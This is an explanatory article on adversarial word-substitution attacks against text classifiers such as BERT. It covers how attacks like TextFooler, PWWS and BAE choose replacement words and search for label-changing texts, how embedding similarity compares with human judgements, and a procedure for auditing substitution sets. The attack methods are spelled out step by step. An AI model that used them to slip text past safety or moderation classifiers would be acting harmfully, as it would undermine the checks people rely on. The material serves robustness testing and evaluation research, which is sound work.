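# Adversarial word substitution in text classifiers, and how embeddings compare with human judgements of meaning

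## How word-substitution attacks work and what counts as success

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or world, sport, business or science for a news item. Most classifiers learn from thousands of texts that people have already labelled, and they do well on ordinary texts. But replacing a few words with near-synonyms can change the label a classifier gives, even though a person reading both versions would label them alike. Researchers call this procedure word substitution and the altered text an adversarial example. An attack is a program that searches for such texts, and the classifier it attacks is called the target classifier.

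Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give one of the smallest cases in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Their classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when an attack changed "film" to "films". (Their caption reverses the two labels, but the figure has them in this order, and the sentence is plainly a bad review.) The change makes no difference that a reader would care about, so the classifier is wrong.

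Other reported successes are less clear. In another example from the same paper, the attack changed "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the label went from positive to negative. Most readers would probably call the second version negative too, so the classifier may well have been right. The mistake would then lie in the similarity measure, which rated "baffling" close enough to "riveting" to replace it. Such measures compare embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words or texts. The classifier also works from embeddings, so a reported success can come from a fault in either the measure or the classifier.

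### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so a classifier first has to turn words into them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a film-review classifier simple enough to follow from end to end. Its dictionary has 10,000 common words and one catch-all entry for every other word. Each entry has an embedding of 128 numbers, so a review of 71 words becomes a table with 71 rows and 128 columns. A recurrent network goes through the rows in order, carrying a memory from each word to the next, and produces a new list of numbers at every step. The next layer averages those lists over the whole review. A final layer, the softmax, turns the result into probabilities: if the scores for positive and negative are a and b, the probability of positive is

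e^a / (e^a + e^b)

and the probability of negative is whatever remains. The classifier outputs the likelier label. With two labels, an attack therefore only has to push one probability across the halfway mark, and several replacements that each move it slightly can do this together.

Word embeddings usually build on an observation that linguists made in the 1950s: words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), starts with simple counts of which words occur near each other. In Wikipedia, "digital" occurs 1,683 times near "data" and 5 times near "pie", while "cherry" occurs 8 times near "data" and 442 times near "pie". A row of such counts is a crude embedding. Methods such as word2vec replace the counts with a much shorter list, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Word2vec trains a small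 model to predict whether one word is likely to occur near another, then uses the model's internal weights as the embeddings. GloVe, another widely used set, starts from counts over the whole collection of text. The individual numbers in these lists have no clear interpretation, and people use the lists by comparing one with another.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings v and w:

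cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| |w|)

Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose "coast" has the made-up embedding (4, 3) and "shore" has (3, 4). The numerator is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Each vector has length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A third word at (−3, 4) would give a numerator of −12 + 12 = 0 with "coast", so those two vectors are at right angles. The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors pointing the same way to −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Doubling "shore" to (6, 8) leaves its cosine with "coast" at 0.96, because dividing by the lengths cancels the change. This is useful with raw counts, where frequent words have longer vectors and would otherwise look similar to everything.

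A high cosine between two words' embeddings is evidence that people use the words in similar contexts, but it does not show that one can replace the other. Using counts for just three context words (pie, data and computer), Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.018 between "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 between "digital" and "information". These values are a sensible guide to topic, but hardly any sentence still works if "information" replaces "digital". Linguists separate similarity, where two words mean nearly the same thing, from association, where they belong together, as coffee and cup do. Embeddings mix the two in proportions that depend on how they are built. For example, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when the embeddings were built using two context words on either side, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when they were built using five.

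Even real synonyms are approximate. The textbook formally defines two words as synonymous if swapping them never changes the conditions under which a sentence is true. "Water" and "H2O" meet this definition, but "H2O" would be out of place in a hiking guide. Words close in meaning can also differ in the attitude they express, as "innocent" and "naive" do. This is a problem for film reviews, because a classifier has to detect attitude to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

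Word2vec and GloVe embeddings are static, meaning that each word has one fixed vector. "Mouse" has the same vector whether it refers to the rodent or the computer device. Contextual embeddings give a word a new vector for each occurrence, computed from the sentence around it. The best-known source of contextual embeddings in this literature is BERT, a network that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT is a masked language model, first trained to fill in hidden words from the words on either side. Researchers then fine-tune it into a classifier by continuing the training on labelled texts. Replacing a word in a model with static embeddings changes only the input vector at that position, whereas in BERT it can also shift the vectors of all the other words.

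### The definition and its constraints

Write f for the target classifier, x for the original text and x′ for the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ask two things of an adversarial example:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

An attack succeeds if the altered text x′ gets a different label from the original text x, and some similarity score between the two stays above a chosen minimum ε. Morris and colleagues use a more general definition, in which x′ must achieve the attack's goal, such as getting any wrong label, and satisfy every constraint in a list of yes-or-no constraints. They also start from texts that the classifier labels correctly, because changing a wrong label might correct it.

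Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, come closer to what everyone has in mind. They imagine an oracle c that always knows the correct label, and require

f(x′) ≠ c(x′) = c(x) = f(x)

Read from right to left, the definition requires that the classifier labelled the original correctly, that the correct label has not changed, and that the classifier now gets it wrong. No program can consult such an oracle, so an attack has to use something computable instead, normally a similarity score. The score and the oracle can disagree. The "baffling" review passed the automatic check, but on most readings its correct label had changed, so it is not an adversarial example under the oracle definition.

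Word-substitution attacks grew out of image recognition, where researchers had found that changing many pixels by amounts too small to see could change a network's answer. In text, a reader can see every replaced word. Papernot and colleagues adapted the method to text in 2016. They calculated the direction in which a word's embedding should move to make the current label less probable, then picked the dictionary word that lay most nearly in that direction. Changing about 9 words in 71 was enough to make their classifier wrong on all 2,000 training reviews, but "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became a sentence beginning "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", and they left meaning and grammar to future work. In 2018 *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, restricted replacements to near neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings,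 which are static embeddings adjusted to pull listed synonyms together and push listed antonyms apart. The attack still changed the label of 97% of the film reviews tested. A year later Jin and colleagues used a similar attack, TextFooler, against BERT. In 2020 *BERT-ATTACK*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, took replacement words from BERT itself to mislead classifiers built on BERT. That same year Morris and colleagues checked altered texts from the 2018 and 2019 attacks against the constraints those attacks were meant to meet, and found frequent violations.

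This required a list of constraints. They give four kinds and illustrate each by spoiling the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in a different way.

- **Semantics.** The meaning has to survive. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint and leaves the grammar perfect.
- **Grammaticality.** The change may not introduce errors. "Shall I compares thee" fails, although everyone can still tell what it means.
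- **Overlap.** The two texts may not differ by too many characters. Writing "5umm3r's", with "compare" garbled as well, goes too far. This constraint matters most for attacks that misspell words. Word-substitution attacks more often limit the share of words replaced.
- **Non-suspicion.** The text must look unaltered. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and is passable grammar, but Shakespeare never wrote "gonna".

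Which of these constraints apply depends on the attack's purpose. A student disguising a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar, and a sentence that looks innocent in a child's homework might look odd in an academic article. Someone testing whether a review classifier is reliable has nobody to deceive, so preserving meaning matters far more than avoiding suspicion. Preserving meaning is also the hardest constraint to check automatically. A program can count characters, and a rule-based checker can find many grammatical errors, but attack designers have to use the cosine similarity between embeddings as a substitute for checking meaning directly.

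### Label, meaning and naturalness

The complaint that people "see through" these attacks can refer to three separate findings. People may give the altered text a different label from the original, which is a failure of label preservation. They may keep the label but deny that the text still means the same, which is a failure of meaning preservation. Or they may agree that the label and meaning are unchanged but still suspect that a program altered the text, which is a failure of naturalness. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) use "validity" for label preservation in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, while other papers use the same word for meaning preservation.

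A substitution can keep a text's correct label but change its meaning or make it sound unnatural. Changing "a dull comedy" to "a dull thriller" changes a review's meaning, but the review stays negative and natural. In one of the TextFooler outputs that Morris and colleagues collected, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction". A reader might well still take it as praise, but would find the wording odd. For film reviews, keeping the meaning is a stricter requirement than keeping the label, because a text that means the same will normally deserve the same label. But if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" can keep the meaning and change the correct label.

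Dyrmishi and colleagues showed altered reviews to 378 people, who gave about 72% of the reviews their original label but identified about 60% as computer-altered.

Which of the three criteria matters depends on the aim of the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an altered text must be both valid and natural to be a relevant threat, since a suspicious reader will not be fooled. This seems right when the aim is to deceive readers, but it is less convincing when the aim is to test the classifier. If people still label a clumsy sentence as positive and the model labels it as negative, the model has made an error, though perhaps on a sentence it would rarely be given. Label preservation is the one criterion needed to decide whether the classifier is at fault. Meaning preservation matters for the narrower claim that the classifier fails on synonyms in particular.

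### The two places where embeddings enter

*TextAttack* (2020), a software library for running attacks, defines each attack by a goal, a way of proposing changes, a set of constraints and a search method. In its version of the 2018 attack, the program proposes up to eight replacements for a word from counter-fitted embeddings. It rejects any replacement whose embedding is more than 0.5 from the original word's, and stops once it has altered 20% of the text. A separate language model filters out words that do not fit the context. All of these steps are part of the tester's program, which uses the target classifier only to get a label and probabilities for each candidate text.

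Alzantot and colleagues describe the attacker's embedding as "independent of the embeddings used by victim models". It is independent in that the attack never uses the classifier's own vectors, but the attacker's and the classifier's embeddings both began from GloVe in their experiment. Jin and colleagues use more embeddings. Two of their target classifiers use GloVe and a third is BERT. Their attack finds synonyms with counter-fitted embeddings, then uses another model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn each whole sentence into a vector so that it can compare the sentence before and after the change.

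An attack can change a text's meaning even when it replaces a word with a synonym. One review in Jin and colleagues' paper calls a film "like a south of the border melrose place". The attack changed "place" to "spot", and the change passed the sentence-encoder check. The two words are good synonyms on their own, but *Melrose Place* is a television series, and a static embedding has only one vector for "place", whether or not the word is part of a title. The altered review no longer makes the reviewer's comparison, so the test is at fault however the classifier labelled it.

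Alzantot and colleagues print a review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". "Regarded slightly funny" is bad English, but nobody would take the result for a favourable review. The classifier had been 78.0% confident that the original was negative and was 59.8% confident that the new version was positive. The tester's measure worked here, at least for "terrible" and "horrific", and the classifier failed. The example alone doesn't show whether the classifier's own embeddings place the two words too far apart or its later layers mishandle them.

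A long review can contain both faults. For example, nine replacements might preserve the review's meaning while a tenth changes its verdict. Someone has to read the replacements to judge how much each fault contributed.

### Datasets and measures of success

Four public collections of text supply most of the experiments. The sizes below are those that Jin and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Training texts | Test texts | Average length in words |
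|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews; ratings of 1 or 2 count as negative, 4 or 5 as positive | 560,000 | 38,000 | 152 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (also called MR) | Single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| AG News | Title and description of a news item; world, sports, business, or science and technology | 120,000 | 7,600 | 43 |

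Text length matters when comparing attack results across datasets. An attack that may replace at most 10% of the words can change about two words in a Rotten Tomatoes sentence and over twenty in an IMDB review.

Papers report the outcome in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a substitution that changes the label. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right afterwards, so it also counts the mistakes that the classifier was making before anyone interfered. When both use the same test texts,

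accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Jin and colleagues' attack reduced a recurrent classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%. That is a drop of 89.5 points out of a possible 89.8, or a success rate of 99.7%.

Neither figure involves a human reader. Both are calculated on the assumption that a text which satisfies the attack's constraints has kept its label, and both change when the constraints do. In the original experiments, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 12.5%. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler against BERT on the same dataset but set limits on it, including a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84 and a maximum of 30% of words replaced. Accuracy under attack was 19.1%, and the success rate was 79.6%. The two groups trained separate copies of BERT and drew candidate synonyms from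 different embeddings, so the limits may not explain the whole gap. In a cleaner comparison, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method and attacked BERT on Rotten Tomatoes twice, the second time with stricter similarity thresholds and a grammar checker. The success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

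## Choosing the replacement words

A stricter similarity threshold lowers an attack's success rate by shortening the substitution set, the list of words that may replace a given word. The number of bad candidates the threshold must remove depends on the source of the words. Testers have used four main sources: a dictionary of synonyms, a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, a masked language model's predictions for the word's position, and synonyms suggested by a large language model.

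### Synonyms from WordNet

WordNet is a lexical database of English that gives each sense of a word its own group of synonyms and lists antonyms separately. It is attractive because a person has judged every pair of synonyms in it. PWWS, an attack from 2019, takes its candidate replacements from WordNet and does not check them further for meaning or grammar.

The weakness of using WordNet is that an attack can pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of the review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's group for that sense contains "recommend" and "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home during a pandemic, and the group for that sense contains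 "recommend", "urge" and "advocate". An attack that pools the groups has three candidates for the review, but only "commend" keeps its meaning. "I highly urge it" is poor English and changes the meaning, though most readers would still take it as praise. A program could avoid this mistake by working out the sense first and using only the matching group, but PWWS pools the groups.

### Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings

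An embedding supplies more candidates than a dictionary, because every word in it has neighbours. In ordinary embeddings, some of those neighbours are opposites, because opposites tend to occur in the same contexts. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and that the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

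Their method starts from finished vectors and moves them so as to reduce a cost with three terms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Write v for a word's original vector and v′ for the moved one. The antonym term adds up, over all listed pairs of antonyms u and w,

max(0, 1 − d(v′ᵤ, v′_w))

Two antonyms with a cosine of 0.96 are 0.04 apart, so they cost 0.96. The cost falls to zero once they are at right angles, and nothing pushes them further. The synonym term adds up, over all listed pairs of synonyms,

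max(0, d(v′ᵤ, v′_w) − 0)

where the 0 is the ideal distance between synonyms. A pair with a cosine of 0.96 costs 0.04 here, and the cost vanishes only when the two vectors point the same way. The last term preserves the original space. For every word i, and every word j that started within 0.2 of it, the method adds

max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ))

This raises the loss when old neighbours move apart but not when they move closer, so a word that moves tends to pull its neighbours along. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, with equal weights in the experiments. Twenty passes of gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, take under two minutes on a laptop.

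Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and those of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", with no opposites left in either list. But "afford" is a verb, "overpriced" means too expensive, and the list for "British" now included "London" and "BBC", which are associated with the word but cannot replace it. The preservation term probably contributes to this, since it keeps words close to their old neighbours whether they are similar in meaning or only associated. A paper on a successor method, *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), points out another weakness, which is that counter-fitting moves each listed pair without considering how the two words relate to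 all the others.

Jin and colleagues chose these vectors for TextFooler because they matched people's ratings of word similarity better than any others at the time. For each word, the attack takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine above 0.7 and drops those with a different part of speech before it runs the sentence-encoder check. Chiang and Lee give the word threshold as 0.5, so anyone who reports a TextFooler result should state the value used. The synonym pairs average less than one per word across the vocabulary of 76,427 words, so nearly all of the 50 neighbours must be there for some reason other than being listed as synonyms.

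Counter-fitted vectors are still used. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that handle images and text together, takes its replacement words from these vectors and uses a masked language model only for words that have no vector.

### Guesses from a masked language model

A static embedding gives the same neighbours for a word in every sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor". A list of synonyms for "poor" may lead to "broke", but a word like "terrible" would fit the sentence. Their attack hides the word and takes the 50 words that BERT rates most likely to fill the gap. It drops any with a different part of speech, and any that bring the sentence encoder's similarity score below 0.8.

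The guesses fit the sentence, but BERT makes them without access to the original word. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the model may well replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". The filters are supposed to catch such cases but don't always. In one IMDB review, BAE changed "this silly film" to "this wonderful film".

In BERT-ATTACK, Li and colleagues leave the word being replaced visible to BERT, so the prediction at that position draws on the word itself as well as its context. In their example, "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as fluent as "cat" if "cat" were hidden. Leaving words visible also takes less computation, because a single pass through BERT yields candidates for every position, while hiding words requires a new pass for each. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for those words the attack combines candidates for the pieces and keeps the combinations to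 which BERT assigns the highest probability.

BERT can suggest antonyms as replacements even when it sees the original word. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues remove antonyms with a dictionary because, they say, BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms. They concede that some of the remaining candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant words. They also found that the attack succeeds more often with more candidates, which gives attack designers a reason to keep the lists long.

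### Asking a language model for synonyms

A large language model can suggest replacement words when given a sentence and an instruction. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGLM-Pro a sentence and asked for 15 synonyms of one word in it, ranked by how well each preserved the sentence's meaning. The prompt also required the synonyms to preserve the sentence's grammar. Their program skipped names and pronouns, because changing part of a name can ruin a sentence. BAE, for example, had turned the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" into "Stupid Teenagers I Died". The program still applied the usual limits on word and sentence similarity. The sentence limit was mainly meant to catch answers that contained more than a list of words.

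TextFooler and BAE were run under the same limits, so the attacks differed mainly in where the candidate words came from. Two evaluators read the texts that fooled the classifier.

| Source of candidates | Success, Rotten Tomatoes | Success, IMDB | Success, Yelp | Evaluators gave the correct label | Evaluators suspected a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours (TextFooler) | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
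| BERT, word hidden (BAE) | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% | 77.2% | 39.1% |
| Prompted language model | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 89.1% | 13.0% |

The evaluators gave the correct label to 90.2% of the original texts, so the prompted replacements barely reduced label preservation. However, they did not produce the most successes. If the evaluators' rates held equally on every dataset, TextFooler would still find more label-preserving texts on IMDB, about 60 per 100 attempts compared with 48 for the prompted replacements. Better candidates make each success more believable, which matters most to a tester who cannot read them all. The percentages are rough because there were only two evaluators, but the gap in suspicion is too wide to be explained by the small number of evaluators.

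### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 AG News texts, changing the label a BERT classifier gave each text. They used a program to tag the sense of each original word in its sentence, then checked whether the replacement was in WordNet's synonym group for that sense. It was in 20.2% of cases. In 75.4% the replacement was a synonym for some other sense, and in about 3.8% it was a form of the original word, such as a verb in another tense. In one news item, "blood" became "lineage" in the phrase "a scientist who analyzed his blood". In another, "Company Wins Grant" became "Company profits yield".

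An appendix to the paper gives slightly different percentages for the same 26,600 words, with 16.2% matched, 73.2% for another sense, and 6.7% in neither group. The automatic tagger must also have made mistakes, but neither problem changes the main result that around three quarters of the swaps used the wrong sense.

For the other sources, they took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and collected 30 candidates for each from counter-fitted embeddings and from BERT. The table gives the average number of each kind among the 30.

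| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

(The paper attributes the hidden-word method to BERT-ATTACK and the visible-word method to BAE. The papers that introduced the two attacks describe them the other way round, but the counts for each method are unaffected.)

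The headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight" shows how each source produces poor replacements. For "private", the counter-fitted list includes "confidentiality", "undercover" and "soldier", the last because a private is a military rank. With the word hidden, BERT's guesses include "google", "facebook" and "ukrainian", all of which could describe a team launching a rocket. With the word visible, they include "personal", "own" and "independent", along with "2012" and "billionaire".

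### What the filters catch

The filters do not appear to remove enough poor candidates to raise the share of synonyms much. Chiang and Lee found that 0.8% of the replacements TextFooler made against BERT on AG News were synonyms in the right sense, compared with 0.7% (0.22 in 30) of the words in the raw candidate lists. The comparison is loose because the attack draws on 50 neighbours rather than 30.

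They tested the filters one at a time, beginning with the cosine between counter-fitted word vectors. Each filter accepts every word that scores above a threshold. Precision is the share of accepted words that are synonyms in the right sense, and recall is the share of all such synonyms that the filter accepts. The area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted for every threshold, is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a random one in these tests. The area was 0.627 when the cosine had to separate synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong sense. The cosine, which ignores the sentence, therefore barely helps to remove wrong-sense synonyms, the most common fault of WordNet lists.

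The area was 0.980 against antonyms. That figure is probably too high, since counter-fitting pushes the vectors of WordNet antonyms apart and Chiang and Lee also took their test antonyms from WordNet. The area against randomly chosen words was 0.900 for frequent words and 0.919 for rare ones, which is better evidence that the cosine removes gross mismatches.

The score against other forms of the same word was 0.433, worse than chance. "Recommends" tends to lie closer to "recommend" than any true synonym, so raising the similarity threshold removes synonyms first and leaves the inflected forms. This happened in the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built, with a word threshold of 0.9 and a sentence threshold of 0.98. When it attacked BERT on AG News, 43.2% of its replacements were forms of the original word and 4.3% were synonyms in the right sense. Typical changes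 were from "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and from "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

A sentence encoder reads the surrounding words, but Chiang and Lee found that one scored texts with antonyms about as high as texts with synonyms, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. They replaced between one and ten words of a text with words of a single kind and compared the encoder's vectors for a 15-word window around the latest change. Even random frequent words left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks commonly set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. Comparing whole texts raised the scores further, because whole texts include more unchanged words. Two encoders tuned on human similarity ratings for sentence pairs separated antonyms better, but one still could not tell right senses from wrong ones very well. Garg and Ramakrishnan had already noticed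 that when BAE inserted extra words as well as replacing some, the encoder's similarity score rose while people's ratings of naturalness fell.

The grammar checker LanguageTool was meant to stop changes like "marketed". To test it, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which it found no errors and used rules to put verbs into the wrong form, producing sentences such as "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal … and sets a world record". They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, and LanguageTool flagged an average of 0.97 errors. The stricter TextFooler therefore used a similarity filter that favours inflected forms and a grammar filter that misses most of the incorrect ones.

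Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found the similarity scores more informative. They asked people to rate 400 replacements in context, pooled from four attacks, and approval rose clearly with both the word cosine and the sentence score. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a pool that includes mask-filling guesses contains many unrelated words, and a score can rank those below near-synonyms even if it cannot distinguish among the near-synonyms.

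Chiang and Lee conclude that texts built from such replacements are unsuitable for testing a classifier because they are not reasonable inputs. This is mostly right for wrong senses and unrelated words, which change the meaning and may change the correct label. It is too strong a conclusion for inflected forms. "World oil marketed" does not change a story's topic, so if the classifier's label changes, that is still an error, though it is not evidence of how the classifier treats synonyms.

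### WordNet as the yardstick

The audit counts a replacement as good only if WordNet connects it with the original word. Chiang and Lee defend this as a minimum requirement, and they did not ask people about the many words that WordNet does not connect with the original. Some of those words would be acceptable, as "independent" would do well enough for "private" in the spaceflight headline.

Human ratings suggest that such cases are common. Hauser and colleagues asked people whether each change preserved the meaning in context, and 24% of TextFooler's replacements averaged above "somewhat agree". Chiang and Lee found that right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms and forms of the same word make up 9.1% of TextFooler's replacements. Even if readers approved of all of these, more than half of the acceptable replacements would have to come from outside WordNet. This comparison is approximate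 because the studies used separate runs of the attack and the ratings also covered Yelp.

Checking replacements against WordNet also ranks the sources in the wrong order. PWWS scores far higher than TextFooler on this check, at 20.2% against 0.8%, but people rated its replacements lower in context, at 2.70 out of 7 against 3.47. They had rated the same kind of WordNet pairs at 3.83 when they saw the two words without a sentence. The drop from 3.83 to 2.70 supports Chiang and Lee's point about wrong senses, but the ranking shows that their percentages can't be used to compare sources.

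*Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021), a study from research on writing aids, gives a better estimate of how many candidates are usable. It collected candidates for 1,132 words in context, partly from Roget's Thesaurus and partly from people's own suggestions. Up to ten judges said whether they would consider using each candidate if they had written the sentence. Of 60.7 candidates per word on average, 4.1 satisfied more than half of the judges, or about two in every thirty. This test is strict, since a writer may reject a word that leaves the meaning intact, but most words in a list made from a thesaurus still do not fit. Of the acceptable candidates, 21.5% came only from people's suggestions. One example is "thought-provoking", which can replace "amazing" in a remark about a research paper, although no thesaurus would normally pair the two.

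The estimate of 0.22 usable replacements in 30 is therefore too low, though the real figure is probably still small. When an attack built on such lists succeeds, the first possibility to consider is that its replacement words weren't usable.

### Building and auditing a substitution set

The following procedure is based on these findings. It is for testing whether a classifier handles synonyms, so the replacement words must preserve meaning.

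1. Decide which words the attack may touch. Exclude names, pronouns and function words such as "the" and "when".
2. Collect candidates from more than one source, and record the source of each. WordNet groups for the sense in the sentence and a prompted language model make a good start. Counter-fitted neighbours and BERT's guesses with the word visible can add words that a dictionary lacks.
3. Remove antonyms with a dictionary, and remove other forms of the original word. Put each remaining candidate into the same grammatical form as the word it replaces, so that little depends on a grammar checker.
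4. Use word cosine and sentence similarity to discard obvious mismatches only. Compare each altered text with the original. BAE, as *TextAttack* implements it, compares it with the version one replacement earlier, which lets the meaning drift a little at every step. People's ratings can help to set the thresholds.
5. Test the filters on replacements known to be bad: antonyms, synonyms for the wrong sense, random words and wrong verb forms. Report what share of each kind gets through.
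6. Have people judge the survivors in their sentences, with the changed word marked. Lee and colleagues saved effort by collecting three judgements on every candidate and seven more only where at least one of the three was favourable. Keep the candidates that most judges accept.
7. Fix the list before running the attack, then judge a random sample of the replacements in its successful texts. The search looks for words that change the label, so it may pick out whatever bad candidates remain. A sample of 100 gives an acceptance rate near one half to within about ten percentage points.

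The sample in the last step is essential when there are too many candidates for people to judge them all. Multiplying the success rate by the share of sampled texts in which every replacement passes gives a rough estimate of how often the classifier fails on real synonyms.

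## Searching for replacements that change the label

Once every word has a substitution set, an attack still has to find a combination of replacements that changes the label, and it can rarely try them all. In a text of 20 words with 8 alternatives for each, every position has 9 options, counting the original word. That makes 9^20 possible texts, or about 1.2 × 10^19, which would take nearly 400 million years to classify at a thousand texts a second. Limiting the number of replacements shrinks the search considerably. Only 12,321 of those texts differ from the original in at most two words, but about 20 million differ in at most four.

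Researchers measure the efficiency of a search by counting its queries. In each query, the classifier is given one text and returns an answer. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) estimates that a thousand queries to a commercial text classifier would cost between 50 cents and a dollar, so a search that needs thousands of queries per text soon becomes expensive.

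### Ranking the words first

TextFooler begins by finding out which words the classifier depends on. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the true label falls:

importance of w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Here F_Y(X) is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label Y for the text X. If deleting the word changes the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. Jin and colleagues then drop function words and go through the remaining words in ranked order as follows.

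1. Collect the candidates for the word and filter them.
2. Put each remaining candidate into the text and query the classifier.
3. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one whose text is most similar to the original according to the sentence encoder, and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the candidate that gives the true label its lowest probability, provided this is lower than before, and go on to the next word.

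This is a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step and never goes back. Suppose the classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever script and gentle humour" a 0.94 probability of being positive. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) Deleting "charming" lowers the probability to 0.71, so the word's importance is 0.23. "Clever" scores 0.14, "gentle" scores 0.05, and the other words score less.

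| Word | Probability of "positive" with each candidate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| charming | delightful 0.92, lovely 0.88, captivating 0.78 | captivating |
| clever | brilliant 0.79, smart 0.72, crafty 0.55 | crafty |
| gentle | tender 0.57, soft 0.48, mild 0.44 | soft |

Both "soft" and "mild" change the label, and the attack chooses "soft" because the sentence encoder scores that version as closer to the original. The search has used 20 queries: one for the original, ten for the deletions and nine for the candidates. Most readers would still call "A captivating film with a crafty script and soft humour" a favourable review, so the classifier is wrong. But the search chose "crafty" over "smart", the better synonym, because "crafty" lowered the probability further. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since "crafty" is fainter praise.

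### Weighing a word by its best replacement

A word can matter a great deal to the classifier and still have no replacement that does any damage. PWWS, the 2019 attack that uses WordNet, allows for this. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) score each word by multiplying two quantities:

score(w) = softmax(S)_w × ΔP_w

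S_w is the word's saliency, or how much the true label's probability falls when an unknown-word marker replaces the word. ΔP_w is how much that probability falls when the attack uses the word's best replacement instead. The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights by dividing each e^(S_w) by the sum of e^(S_w) over all words. The attack then makes the best replacements in order of score until the label changes.

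All saliencies are measured from the same starting probability, so two of them can differ by at most 1, and their weights by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. The effect of the replacement therefore usually matters more than the saliency. In the invented review, suppose the saliencies equal the deletion scores, and that replacing "charming" with "captivating" alone lowers the probability by 0.16, while replacing "clever" with "crafty" alone lowers it by 0.20. Before the weights are divided by their common sum, "charming" scores e^0.23 × 0.16 = 0.20 and "clever" scores e^0.14 × 0.20 = 0.23. PWWS would therefore start with "clever", although TextFooler started with "charming".

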